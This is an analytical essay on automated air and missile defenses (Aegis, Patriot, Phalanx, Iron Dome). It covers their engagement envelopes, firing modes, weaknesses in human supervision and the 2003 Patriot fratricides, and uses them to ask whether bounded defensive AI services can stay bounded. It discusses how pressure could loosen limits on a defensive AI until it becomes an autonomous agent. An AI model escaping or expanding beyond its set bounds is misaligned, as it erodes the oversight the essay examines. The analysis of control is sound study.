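# Automated air and missile defenses as a model for bounded defensive AI

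## Automated air defenses and the case for bounded defensive AI

An automated air defense system uses radars, computers and weapons to find objects in the air, identify the threats, and shoot at them. People operate these systems, but several have a setting in which the computer carries out the whole process, including firing, unless somebody stops it. Armed forces have had that setting available for more than forty years. The best-known examples are Aegis and Phalanx, which protect warships; Patriot, the US Army's main ground-based system; and Iron Dome, which Israel built to stop rockets.

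*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) cites a count of 89 states that operate some kind of air defense system. Fewer have systems that can fire without a new human order while a person watches. Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*, a volume written for NATO, gives a 2015 count of at least 30 nations that had or were developing such defenses.

Navies automated their air defenses because they had less and less time to respond to an attack. In the Second World War, a naval gunner still tracked an enemy plane by hand, using a gunsight that corrected for the distance the plane would cover before the shell arrived. Supersonic aircraft and guided missiles left much less time for that. In 1967, Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with low-flying anti-ship missiles, and navies concluded that their existing defenses were too slow. Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that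 can find, track and fire at a missile by itself, was developed in the following decade.

### One missile, from detection to assessment

Suppose an enemy launches a short-range ballistic missile at an airfield guarded by a Patriot battery. The battery has one radar, six to eight launchers and a truck-mounted control station. According to *Patriot*, a reference page by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), only the control station has people in it, two to four at a time.

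The first step is *detection*, in which the radar sends out pulses and picks up an echo. Birds, weather and electronic interference can also produce an echo, so the radar looks again. In *tracking*, the computer links successive echoes into a *track*, a running estimate of one object's position and motion. Every later step uses the track because nobody in the control station can see the object itself. A track can even exist when there is no object, as happened to one Patriot unit in 2003.

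The software then *classifies* the track, or decides what kind of object it is, mainly by its speed, height and path. A ballistic missile comes down steeply and very fast, while an airliner flies level and much more slowly. A third category, the anti-radiation missile, matters a great deal to a Patriot crew because it homes on a radar's emissions and so threatens the battery itself.

*Identification* is the separate decision about whether an object is friendly, hostile or unknown. The main tool is IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. IFF exists to prevent *fratricide*, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. A correct answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is weak evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft may have a broken transponder or the wrong code, and civilian aircraft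 do not carry the military codes. For that reason, as Bode and Watts describe, the system also compares the track with approved engagement zones, which planners draw up from the known flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft.

IFF is of little help in identifying the missile in this example. Ballistic missiles carry no transponder, so once the software has classified a track as a ballistic missile falling toward the airfield, the crew has every reason to treat it as hostile. But if the software has misclassified the track, the identification step may not catch the mistake.

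The next step is the decision to fire. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, breaks it into three questions in *Patriot Wars*. Is the object hostile? Is it a valid target under the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when a unit may use force? If it is both, should the battery shoot? When several threats arrive together, the computer also ranks them by criteria that people set beforehand. The operating mode then determines whether the system waits for a person's approval or fires unless a person stops it.

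At *launch*, an interceptor leaves its canister. Patriot uses two families of interceptors. The older PAC-2 flies toward the target on commands from the ground and destroys it with an exploding warhead. The newer PAC-3 has to hit the target directly. It carries a small radar for the final approach, so the last part of the search happens on board, outside the crew's control. An operator can still abort the interceptor in flight.

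The last step is *assessment*, when the crew needs to know whether the threat is still coming and whether there is time for another shot. The battery often fires a second missile before the crew knows whether the first has worked. According to CSIS, a battery fired two PAC-3 missiles at one target in a March 2001 test. The first hit the target, and the second destroyed itself once the target was gone.

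For a ballistic missile, the entire sequence may last a few minutes or less. Each step takes the previous step's result as given. This is efficient when the results are right, but an early error can pass through the later steps just as quickly.

### The four systems

The sequence is broadly the same for all four systems, although they do very different jobs.

| System | What it protects | Against what | Rough range | In service since | Who sets its mode |
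|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | A warship and the ships near it; some versions also protect territory | Aircraft, anti-ship missiles, ballistic missiles | Hundreds of kilometers with its longest-range interceptors | 1983 | The ship's crew, under its captain |
| Patriot | Airfields, cities, troops | Aircraft, drones, cruise and ballistic missiles | Tens of kilometers, and more against high-flying aircraft | Early 1980s | The battery's crew, under orders from higher command |
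| Phalanx | One ship, or one base in the land version | Missiles and aircraft already close by, small boats; rockets and shells on land | A few kilometers at most | 1980 | The crew of the ship or base |
| Iron Dome | Towns and bases | Rockets, artillery shells, drones | Tens of kilometers | 2011 | The battery's crew |

The ranges are only orders of magnitude because manufacturers measure an air defense's maximum range against large, clumsy targets, such as tanker aircraft at medium to high altitude, as the military analyst Justin Bronk pointed out to Bode and Watts. The range against a low, agile target is likely to be much smaller. Patriot's date is also approximate, because CSIS has the Army activating the first battalion in May 1982, while Hawley puts the initial fielding in January 1984.

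Phalanx is the clearest example of *point defense*, the defense of one ship, site or small area against weapons already heading for it. Patriot and Iron Dome cover wider areas, and Aegis covers the widest. Systems that cover a smaller area are easier to bound tightly, because very few harmless objects fly fast and straight at a warship from a few kilometers away. A system that monitors hundreds of kilometers of sky will have airliners in view for much of the day.

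### Automation and autonomy

Writers on weapons use "automated" and "autonomous" loosely, often interchangeably, but Bode and Watts offer a workable distinction. An *automated* function runs through a fixed sequence of programmed steps. An *autonomous* function selects among several possible actions based on what its sensors detect, within limits that people programmed. Neither word implies much intelligence. A robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous in this sense because it changes direction when it bumps into things.

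In the opening chapter of the Williams and Scharre volume, Scharre defines autonomy as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. He warns that people use the word for three separate things: how closely a human supervises the machine, how sophisticated its decision-making is, and which task it has taken over. A toaster and a land mine both work by a simple mechanical switch with no human involved after activation, but they differ enormously in risk because their tasks differ. So it makes more sense to ask which functions of a system are autonomous than to ask whether the system is. Patriot in automatic mode can fire autonomously, but it has no autonomy in choosing what to defend, because soldiers drive it to the site.

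Air defenses count as autonomous weapons under some governments' definitions but not others. The US military defines an autonomous weapon as any system that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the category explicitly includes weapons that an operator supervises, so an air defense in automatic mode falls within it. British doctrine of 2011 and 2017 reserved the word for systems capable of "understanding higher-level intent and direction", a far higher standard that none of the four systems comes close to meeting. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the British wording was out of line with other countries' and urged the government to change it. The US definition is more helpful here because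 it depends on whether a machine can fire without anyone deciding on that particular shot.

### The question about AI

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a long technical report, Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that developers could deliver very capable AI as a large collection of services, each performing particular tasks. Much earlier writing had pictured a single machine mind pursuing its own goals. In Drexler's model, agents would be one kind of product among many. An *agent* is a system that chooses actions for their expected effect on a goal and adapts them when circumstances change. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that the model still fitted the field quite well, although language models had developed in ways he had not anticipated.

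This scheme is made up of *bounded AI services*, AI systems that each perform one defined task with limited scope, resources and duration, and pursue no goals beyond it. Sotala (2020), drawing on a summary of Drexler's report, gives translation as an example. A superhuman translator would need to know a great deal about history, science and engineering. It would still count as a service because the definition limits what a system does, not how much it knows, and the translator only takes in a text, returns a text and stops.

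Translation is an easy case, though, because the translator can usually take another second over a sentence and no one is rewriting the text to defeat it. A skeptic will ask whether the service model also works for defense, such as protecting a computer network from a hostile AI system. The attacker moves faster than a person can approve each countermeasure, and it learns from each blocked attack and tries something else. The people in charge therefore have a constant reason to loosen the limits on the defense. They might let it act without approval, then use more tools, then plan ahead, and after enough such steps it would be an agent. If defense always leads to this, the service model fails where the stakes are highest.

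Air defense looks like a counterexample because it is fast, adversarial and apparently bounded. Bode and Watts report that many close-in systems need only about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. The people who design and launch missiles want them to get through, and change their methods when they don't. Scharre notes that militaries had used these weapons only narrowly, for the immediate defense of bases and vehicles with people in them, where a supervisor could stop an engagement and could physically reach the hardware if the software failed. For years US policy set much the same limits. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons let supervised systems select and engage targets in local defense against attacks that were time-critical or meant to saturate the defense by sending more weapons than it could engage in the time available. The directive barred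 these systems from selecting human beings as targets. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, wrote in 2020 that Iron Dome and Phalanx seemed to stay within meaningful human control because they work within tight parameters in fairly controlled surroundings, aim at munitions and leave room for a human override.

The counterexample must pass two tests. The first is whether the bounds have historically held under pressure. Bode and Watts think the Campaign was too generous. They argue that the speed and complexity of these systems have left operators with control that is meaningless in some firing decisions. Hard evidence supports them, including the fatal shootdowns of two allied aircraft by Patriot batteries in 2003. Hawley, who had warned the Army about the automatic mode more than a decade before those deaths, still objects only to careless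 use of highly automated air defense, which he considers necessary against large numbers of incoming ballistic missiles.

The second test is whether the reasons the bounds held, where they did hold, also apply to AI. Even a perfect safety record would not settle this. Phalanx may be easy to bound because a missile has to cross open air to reach the ship, at a speed and on a path that radar can measure, and because its crew can walk over and cut the power. If those facts mostly explain why its bounds held, a defense against hostile software would need equivalents before air defense's record could count as evidence that it can be bounded too.

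## How an engagement envelope is specified

An air defense system's *engagement envelope* is the set of conditions under which it may fire. The conditions can cover the kind of target, its speed, height and position, the time, and the operating mode. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot as able to select and engage targets "under defined conditions". These three systems and Iron Dome each define the conditions differently. Armed forces are more willing to publish the kinds of conditions they use than the exact numbers, because an enemy who knew the lowest target speed at which Phalanx would fire could build a missile that flew slightly slower.

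### Phalanx

Phalanx has the simplest envelope. Each mount carries a search radar, a tracking radar and a gun, and General Dynamics' *PHALANX Close In Weapon System* (2024), a manufacturer's brochure, calls it the only close-in weapon in service that can do everything from searching to checking the kill autonomously. The computer does not use IFF. It applies three tests to what its own radars measure:

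- Is the object coming closer?
- Is its speed between a set minimum and a set maximum?
- Is it heading for the ship, or could it still turn and hit the ship?

The crew can adjust the two speed limits within a range the designers fixed. A helicopter flying away from the ship fails the first test, a seagull fails the second, and a plane crossing far astern fails the third. A friendly jet flying fast and straight at the ship passes all three, because none of them checks whose aircraft it is. To avoid firing on it, the crew has to keep friendly aircraft off that approach and be careful about when it puts the gun in automatic.

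The gun has two main operating modes. In automatic mode, the computer picks the target and fires. In manual mode, the computer still finds and evaluates the target and recommends firing, but a sailor has to fire the gun, either from a local panel or from the combat information center, the room from which the crew directs combat. A hold-fire control keeps the gun from firing even when a target has passed every test.

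### Aegis

A Phalanx crew adjusts a few numbers in rules that somebody else wrote, whereas an Aegis crew writes many of the rules itself. The Aegis crew enters *doctrine statements*, if-then rules that set how the system treats any track with certain characteristics (Montgomery 2019, *Trust in the Machine*, a Naval War College paper). The "if" part can refer to the track's range, bearing, height, course, speed, identity and IFF response, and to whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater. It can also refer to the *closest point of approach*, the smallest distance at which the object will pass the ship if it holds its course.

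The "then" part can set how far the system goes toward firing. Scharre visited the Navy's Aegis training center in Virginia for *Army of None* (2018), which describes four levels.

| Level | What the computer does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Supplies the track | Directs the engagement and fires |
| Semi-Auto | Prepares part of the shot | Makes the final decision to fire |
| Auto SM | Prepares more of the shot | Takes a positive action before anything fires |
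| Auto-Special | Fires at any track that meets the criteria | Watches, and can stop the engagement |

The mode names don't reliably indicate how much is automated. In Auto SM, a sailor must still act before any missile leaves the ship. Auto-Special is the only mode in which the system fires without a new human decision.

A crew can apply different levels to different targets at the same time, such as Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which may give less warning. Crews also group statements into packages. One kind is for when there is time to examine each threat. Another, which the crew can activate with one button, is for a saturation attack, when the ten or twelve people on watch could not keep up.

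Drafting starts months before a ship deploys. A board of officers and senior enlisted sailors studies the expected missions and the intelligence on the region, then recommends statements to the captain. Only the captain can activate them, but he or she may delegate that authority in written orders to the tactical action officer on watch. Montgomery adds that the crew should update the statements when the ship moves to a region with different threats. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US military specification, likewise treats doctrine as something people insert by hand to adjust the system's automated reactions.

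The ship also has a physical safeguard, the Fire Inhibit Switch. Until someone inserts a key and turns it to green, no voltage reaches the launchers, so the software cannot fire a missile whatever doctrine is active. When the ship arrives in a new region, the crew tests its doctrine safely by keeping the switch at red, activating the doctrine, and checking whether anything nearby would have triggered a shot.

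Scharre watched a crew go through the levels of automation in a simulator. Firing manually took well under a minute, and Semi-Auto took less than half as long. In Auto-Special, the missiles launched within seconds of the officer turning the key to green, and he immediately turned it back to red. Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the training center, told Scharre that he was comfortable sailing for months with no doctrine active. The automatic engagement envelope is then empty, but the crew can activate a doctrine in seconds.

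This flexibility can make the rules hard to follow. Montgomery interviewed Aegis operators and traced much of their distrust of automatic firing to the fallibility of radar and to the fact that they did not fully understand how doctrine statements interact. If ten active statements can each authorize a shot, the envelope contains every track that satisfies at least one of them, so the tenth may let in an airliner that the other nine exclude. Galluch's answer was to test how the statements overlap before a crew needs them.

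### Patriot

In *semi-automatic* mode Patriot waits for approval, and in *automatic* mode it fires unless an operator stops it. When approval is needed, according to CSIS, the tactical control officer approves the target and confirms that the rules of engagement allow the shot, and the tactical control assistant sends the launch command.

The mode can depend on the type of target. Hawley describes batteries in 2003 that were in automatic mode specifically for ballistic missiles. He considers semi-automatic mode inadequate for those targets because the engagement is too complex and too short for a person to take part in each step.

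Patriot's software classifies a track by its flight profile. A fast dive toward the radar, for example, suggests an anti-radiation missile. The exact criteria are not public. If a battery is in automatic mode for ballistic missiles only, the classification also determines whether a person must approve the shot. If the software mislabels an aircraft as a ballistic missile, the aircraft appears hostile and the battery can fire on it without human approval.

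Patriot crews also had much less say in the rules than Aegis crews. According to Scharre, operators in 2003 could choose among a handful of modes, but designers had set the rules within those modes years earlier. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier American system of the 1970s designed to fight the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there is more air traffic and more room for mistakes. Hawley's main complaint is that its automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, giving operators few chances to influence an engagement in progress.

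Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system enters service. That fits Patriot in 2003 well, but it fits Aegis less well because a ship's captain can change much of the envelope at sea.

A Patriot crew can also impose a hold by putting its launchers on standby, so that the computer stays in automatic mode but cannot fire. Commanders adopted this arrangement after the first fatal shootdown of 2003 because they wanted a second look before each shot. But if a track already meets the conditions for engagement, an order to bring the launchers to ready is in effect an order to fire, which contributed to the second shootdown.

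### Iron Dome

Iron Dome's envelope depends on where a rocket will land. A simple rocket has no power or steering after its motor burns out, so a few seconds of radar tracking are enough to predict the rest of its path. The software compares the predicted impact point with a map of defended areas, which people have drawn around towns, bases and other sites. If the rocket will land in an empty field, the system does not intercept it.

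The basic calculation is school physics. Ignoring air resistance, a rocket at height *h*, with horizontal speed *u* and upward speed *w*, will land at a horizontal distance of

*d* = *u* × (*w* + √(*w*² + 2*gh*)) / *g*

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². Take a rocket at 3,000 meters, moving forward at 300 m/s and upward at 200 m/s. It will land about 15.7 km further on. If the radar overestimates the upward speed by 2 percent, the predicted point moves by about 200 meters, and a 2 percent error in the horizontal speed moves it by about 315 meters. Real software has to account for drag and wind as well. Errors of this size matter when a field and an apartment block are 200 meters apart, so planners need a margin around the places they want to protect.

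The rule saves interceptors and spares the crew many decisions. It also makes the typical error a missed interception, in which the software wrongly predicts that a rocket will land in a field and the rocket perhaps destroys a house. The prediction depends on the rocket continuing to fall freely, so it is less reliable against a weapon that can steer late in its flight.

An Iron Dome crew can authorize or stop an interception, and the system can also launch by itself. Israel has published much less about these settings than the US Navy has about the four levels of Aegis.

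### Orders from higher command

The crew's settings sit inside limits that come from further up. The most important is the *weapons control status*, an order that tells air defense units how sure they must be before they fire. American and allied forces use three:

- *Weapons free*: units may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly.
- *Weapons tight*: units may fire only at objects they have identified as hostile.
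- *Weapons hold*: units may fire only in self-defense or on a specific order.

Weapons free and weapons tight differ in how they treat unidentified aircraft. Under weapons free, a unit may fire on a friendly jet with a broken transponder. Under weapons tight, it may do so only if something else about the jet leads it to classify the jet as hostile. Even under weapons hold, a unit may fire in self-defense if it believes an anti-radiation missile is heading for its radar. That belief comes from the classifier, so a classification error can still lead the unit to fire.

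The American Mind's *Machines Under Command*, an opinion essay, proposes using the same three statuses for all autonomous weapons. It would allow free or tight status where missiles arrive faster than people can react. In a crowded city it would require hold, which it takes to mean that a human authorizes each engagement. The proposal is sensible but limited, because a status only sets how certain an identification must be and does nothing to make it correct.

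Commanders also decide what a battery should protect, and its equipment determines how much of that it can cover. According to CSIS, a 1993 upgrade let Patriot crews place launchers up to 10 km from the radar, which reportedly raised the defended area from 10–20 square kilometers to roughly 50–100. Radars of that generation cover only a sector of the sky, so the direction the crew points them is also part of the envelope.

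### The general form

The four systems can be described with one rule. Write *x̂* for the system's estimates of a track's features, such as its class, speed, height and IFF response. The hat is the usual mathematical mark for an estimate. Write *E* for the set of values that people have permitted. Then the system fires when

(*x̂* is in *E*) **and** (the mode allows it) **and** (no hold is in force).

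Automatic mode allows the shot as soon as the first condition is true, while semi-automatic mode allows it once a person has approved. For Iron Dome, *x̂* includes the predicted impact point. Weapons control status changes *E*. For example, moving from free to tight removes unidentified tracks from the permitted set.

People define the envelope *E* with real objects in mind, but the computer can only compare it with estimates. Let *x* be an object's true properties and *x̂* the system's estimate of them. If *x* lies outside *E* but *x̂* lies inside, the system will fire at something its makers and crew meant to exclude, even though the software has followed its instructions exactly. The envelope therefore limits what the system fires at only as well as the sensors and classifier estimate those properties.

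The accuracy of the estimates also depends on the environment. An article from CIMSEC, a naval policy forum, explains that temperature, humidity, wind and sea state affect how radar energy travels, and that clutter from land, sea and rain can break up a track. It charts the distance at which an Aegis radar began tracking a target in 20 live-fire exercises under differing conditions. Montgomery notes that such conditions can make a radar report contacts that do not exist or miss ones that do, and that the Aegis radar's error rate is classified. A change in the weather can therefore change the envelope in practice, even if the crew leaves every number in the doctrine statement the same.

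*E* can be wrong even if the sensors are perfect. Radar can't measure hostility, so the people who write the rules have to use speed, height and heading as stand-ins, and a friendly object can match a hostile one on all three.

### One rule and four tracks

Suppose a destroyer's captain has activated this invented doctrine statement, and the Fire Inhibit Switch is at green:

> IF a track is in the air and inbound, AND its range is under 20 km, AND its height is under 3,000 m, AND its speed is over 270 m/s, AND its closest point of approach is under 1 km, AND it has given no valid military IFF reply, THEN engage in Auto-Special.

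Four inbound tracks appear.

| What is really there | Range | Height | Speed | Closest approach | Military IFF reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An anti-ship missile | 18 km | 15 m | 300 m/s | 0.1 km | None | Fires |
| An airliner at cruising height | 15 km | 10,500 m | 240 m/s | 0.5 km | None | Does not fire |
| A friendly jet in a dive, with a broken transponder | 12 km | 2,000 m | 290 m/s | 0.6 km | None | Fires |
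| Nothing; interference has produced a false return | 9 km | 40 m | 320 m/s | 0.3 km | None | Fires |

The rule correctly selects the missile, which is a minute away from the ship. It also correctly excludes the airliner, even though the airliner's route passes almost overhead and it carries no military transponder. The airliner is 7,500 meters too high and 30 m/s too slow, so the system would have to mismeasure both its altitude and its speed before firing on it. A doctrine statement gives the best protection it can when it combines overlapping conditions like these.

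With the friendly jet, the radar has measured the speed, height and course correctly, but the rule is at fault. The captain could spare the jet by raising the speed threshold to 295 m/s, but that would also spare an enemy missile flying at 290 m/s. As long as some missiles fly at the same speed as some jets, no speed threshold will separate them. A procedure such as a safe corridor for returning aircraft can help, and so can a person who has heard the pilot on the radio. In Auto SM, that person would have to act before the ship fired, if there was time.

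Adjusting the speed or height limits would not exclude the false return, because its track has the features of a missile. The captain could require the track to last another four seconds before the system may fire. Many false returns would disappear in that time, but a real missile at 300 m/s would come 1.2 km closer. The Navy decided that the self-defense system on its aircraft carriers and amphibious ships could fire automatically only if false engagements were many years apart on average. False tracks that appear near the ship and look threatening must therefore be just as rare. The system's software keeps a quality score for each track to help screen out false ones.

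### Limits on inputs, effects and duration

Bode and Watts sort the proposed limits on autonomous weapons into those that come from design, the circumstances of use, and the human role in the decision. Asking what has to work for a limit to hold also helps in judging how far to trust it.

Every condition in the invented statement is a *limit on inputs*. It restricts which tracks the system may fire at, and it holds only if the estimates are right. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes target libraries, which also limit inputs. An autonomous weapon compares what it detects with a library of approved targets and does not attack if it finds no match.

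A *limit on effects* restricts how much damage the system can do, whatever it fires at. Phalanx holds 1,550 rounds and fires up to 4,500 a minute, according to General Dynamics, so it can empty its magazine in about 21 seconds. Its shells reach a few kilometers at most, and the land version's shells destroy themselves in the air so they don't fall on people below. A Patriot battery with six launchers of older PAC-2 missiles has 24 shots before it reloads, while one with eight launchers full of the smallest PAC-3 type has 128. These limits hold even if all the computer's estimates are wrong.

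Limits on effects are dependable but loose, since 24 missiles could bring down many aircraft. They also apply only to individual units, and Scharre points out that a flaw in one autonomous weapon is likely to be in every other weapon of the same type, so the total damage could be many times what one magazine allows. An abort command can reduce the damage further, as when the crew in the Aegis simulator destroyed its own missile in flight, but somebody has to realize in time that the shot was a mistake.

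A *limit on duration* restricts how long the system can fire without a new decision. The Aegis captain who sails with no doctrine active and the officer who turns the key back to red after each shot both use one. Work notes that Aegis and Patriot can return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby. The Pentagon's autonomy directive, as he quotes it, also calls for weapons to finish an engagement within the time the commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. His example of a weapon that could not satisfy this concern is LOCAAS, a small flying munition that could fly as far as 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for missile launchers, or a larger area if it had used less fuel on the way. Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially with a larger area or a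 longer search.

How long Auto-Special stays active can greatly affect how often a ship fires at nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that a false return meeting all the conditions of the captain's statement appears once every 2,000 hours on average. A ship that left Auto-Special active all year (8,760 hours) would fire at nothing about four times a year. A ship with the same radar and doctrine statement that activated it for 12 hours a year would do so about once in 167 years.

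The real benefit is probably smaller, because a captain chooses those 12 hours for when an attack seems likely, and jamming, debris and friendly jets returning from combat are all more common then. Keeping the system off is also dangerous. Montgomery's paper opens with a fictional attack on an American destroyer whose Fire Inhibit Switch is off, and the missiles are less than five seconds away by the time the crew sounds the alarm.

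## Short time windows and human supervision

A warship's radar cannot detect a low-flying missile until the missile comes over the horizon, so the curve of the Earth limits how long the crew has to respond.

### The time available

From a height *h* above a sphere of radius *R*, the horizon lies at a distance of about √(2*Rh*). For the Earth, that works out to 3.57 km times the square root of the height in meters. Radar waves bend slightly downward in the atmosphere and so reach a little past the visible horizon. Engineers allow for this by treating the Earth's radius as a third larger than it is, which raises the factor to 4.12. The missile is also above the surface, so its own horizon distance adds to the radar's:

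*d* ≈ 4.12 × (√*a* + √*t*)

Here *d* is the detection distance in kilometers, and *a* and *t* are the heights of the antenna and the target in meters. With an antenna at 20 meters and a missile at 5 meters, *d* is about 28 km. A missile flying at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 92 seconds. One flying at 850 m/s takes about 33 seconds.

The same radar could in principle detect an airliner at 10,000 meters from 430 km away, half an hour before it passed overhead. A taller mast doesn't help much against either missile, because the distance to the radar horizon grows with the square root of the antenna's height. Doubling that height to 40 meters would give the crew about 25 more seconds against the slower missile and 9 more against the faster one.

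The crew can't spend all of this time deciding, because an interceptor needs time to reach the missile. Suppose, for illustration, that the interceptor averages 1,000 m/s, that the ship must destroy the missile at least 3 km away, and that the crew needs 5 seconds to see whether a shot has worked. Under these assumptions, the time for deciding runs out quickly.

| Missile speed | Detection to impact | Time to decide, if the ship fires once | Time to decide, if the ship keeps time for a second shot |
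|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 92 s | 79 s | 69 s |
| 850 m/s | 33 s | 26 s | 11 s |

The 11 seconds are calculated backward from the second launch. The second interceptor must launch when the fast missile is 5.6 km away. For the crew to know by then that the first interceptor missed, the miss must have happened when the missile was 9.8 km away, so the first interceptor must have launched when it was 18.1 km away. The missile reaches that distance 11 seconds after it crosses the horizon. In that time, the radar must also confirm the track and the software must classify it.

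A crew as fast as the one Scharre watched in the Aegis simulator could handle a single slow missile by hand. Against the fast missile, it might manage one semi-automatic shot but probably wouldn't have time for a second.

A close-in gun leaves even less time. If its shells can hit a missile 2 km away, the slow missile is within reach for less than 7 seconds and the fast one for less than 2.5, and the shells' flight takes up part of that time. A sailor might be able to press a button in that time but could not check whether the computer had chosen the right target.

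### Deciding in advance

People therefore have to make most of the decision before a missile appears. A captain who activates an automatic mode for the next six hours is judging a category of objects, most of which will never appear. Deciding early lets the captain consult intelligence officers, test the settings and think without an alarm sounding. But a decision made at noon can't take account of a damaged friendly jet whose pilot calls on the radio at two o'clock, unless somebody is watching and can stop the shot.

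Hawley distinguishes two ways that person can be involved. In *in-the-loop control*, people keep selected key functions and make all or most of the decisions. In *on-the-loop control*, which he also calls *supervisory control*, the machine does the whole task while a person sets its goals, monitors it and intervenes when necessary. Patriot uses in-the-loop control in its semi-automatic mode and on-the-loop control in its automatic mode.

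Having an operator in the loop differs most from having one on the loop when the operator does nothing. If the operator is distracted, a battery with an operator in the loop holds its fire and may let a missile through, while one with an operator on the loop fires and may destroy something the software has misidentified.

If *f* harmless tracks a year meet the conditions for automatic fire, and the supervisor stops a fraction *c* of those engagements in time, the system makes *f* × (1 − *c*) wrongful shots a year. For the invented ship in the previous section that left Auto-Special active all year, *f* was about four. If the supervisor stopped half of those engagements, the ship would still fire at about two harmless tracks a year. Much of the dispute over supervised weapons is about how large *c* is in practice.

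### Why people supervise badly

Hawley thinks human supervision often adds little. In 2004, the commanding general at Fort Bliss, then the home of the Army's air defense school, asked how to keep Patriot crews vigilant at the right moment, describing their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley considers sustained vigilance unrealistic to expect of anyone. Watching a screen on which nothing unusual happens is hard, stressful mental work, and people cannot keep it up for long. Automation can make it harder, since a more complex system has more indicators to check even though it leaves the operator with less to do.

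After long stretches of good performance, operators come to believe that the system is always right and skip checks they would otherwise make. Hawley names this over-trust as a major contributor to the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. Because of it, *c* can fall when *f* falls. Suppose engineers improve the software so that *f* drops from 4 to 0.4, but the crew now catches only 10 percent of the errors instead of 50 percent. Wrongful shots fall from 2 a year to 0.36, which is about a 5.6-fold improvement rather than the tenfold one the engineers might have expected.

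Even an alert supervisor is at a disadvantage when stepping in. Hawley cites considerable evidence that people who have been out of the loop take longer to notice a problem, work out what is happening, and act. During the general's minute of panic, the crew was scrambling to do this. A crew facing a fast sea-skimming missile would have less than a minute.

Over months and years, operators also lose skills that they rarely use. Airlines have seen this in pilots who rely heavily on automated flight controls. Simulator training helps, but a supervisor's skill matters most in extreme situations, which are the hardest to rehearse. After 2003 the Army taught Patriot trainees to query the system about its classifications and trained them on incidents like the shootdowns. Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in later operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

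Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". In the formula, *c* is close to zero even though a person is sitting at the console. For about 20 years, US policy had required air defenses to remain under "positive human control", but Hawley says nobody clearly defined the term. In his experience, officials were satisfied with little more than "a warm body" at the control station. He admits that after 35 years he is no longer sure what adequate training would be.

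Researchers call the resulting position the *dangerous middle ground* of automation. The machine handles ambiguous cases too poorly to work without people, but people who have been watching instead of doing cannot reliably correct its mistakes. Manual control would make the defense too slow, and removing the people would leave nobody to catch the errors. Hawley expects air defense to stay in this position for the foreseeable future. He regards the resulting accidents as "normal" in the sense used by the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some systems have so many interacting parts that occasional failures are inevitable.

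Some organizations do much better than others in risky and unpredictable work. Hawley's examples are air traffic control, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers, where crews routinely look for small errors before they grow. He did not think Patriot units met that standard in 2017. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because an air traffic controller directs real aircraft on every shift, while a Patriot operator may wait years for a real missile.

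Hawley's evidence is stronger on how supervision fails than on how often it does. It comes from one weapon system and from research on other automation, such as cockpits, and it does not give a value for *c*. But he first gave his warnings in 1992, so he was not just explaining events after they happened.

### Bode and Watts's study

To look for the same problem more widely, Bode and Watts catalogued the automated and autonomous features of 28 air defense systems from around the world. They then studied how people and machines interacted in four systems that had shot down civilian or friendly military aircraft.

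They found that as armed forces delegated more tasks to machines, the operator's job changed from active control to passive supervision. Operators ended up with "minimal but impossibly complex roles", because the machine does nearly everything but the operator must judge in seconds whether it has done it correctly. They call some human control meaningless for this reason, but they also mean that it has come to matter less over time, as each new delegation has made the next one seem normal.

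In their view, this history has created an unspoken norm that a reduced human role is acceptable, while diplomats were still debating what the role should be. To reverse it, they want international law to require three things of any operator:

- an understanding of how the system chooses targets and where it tends to go wrong
- enough knowledge of the surrounding situation
- the ability to scrutinize the machine's choice instead of simply trusting it

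The operator should also be able to abort the attack. Training can provide much of the understanding, but examining a particular choice takes time. A crew facing the 850 m/s missile would have only a few seconds to do this, and the crew of a close-in gun would have almost no time. Read strictly, the proposal would rule out automatic fire against the missiles that navies designed it to stop.

How strictly to read what Bode and Watts ask for depends on when a human must make a decision for it to count. They give the most weight to control at the point of use, and less to decisions made during research and development. An Aegis captain's choice of doctrine falls somewhere in between, because the captain makes it on the scene for a particular day and place, but before the target appears. A well-run Aegis ship can satisfy much of what they ask if that choice counts, but hardly any close-in defense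 can if only scrutiny of the individual shot counts.

The study is more convincing about the direction of change than about how common the problem is. Bode and Watts chose their four cases because something had gone badly wrong, so the cases cannot show how often supervisors succeed.

### When close supervision loses the battle

Requiring a person to approve each shot can also get people killed. Suppose six missiles arrive together at 850 m/s, and one officer needs 5 seconds to approve each shot. The officer can approve only five shots in the 26 seconds available for single shots, so the sixth missile gets through even if all five interceptors hit.

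Hawley accepts this. He writes that a saturation attack by ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators in the loop, as well as operators who are "too closely on-the-loop", meaning that they distrust the automation and keep interfering with it. After the second shootdown in 2003, the Air Force required Patriot units to get specific authorization for every engagement. Hawley says that this in effect took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to request authorization.

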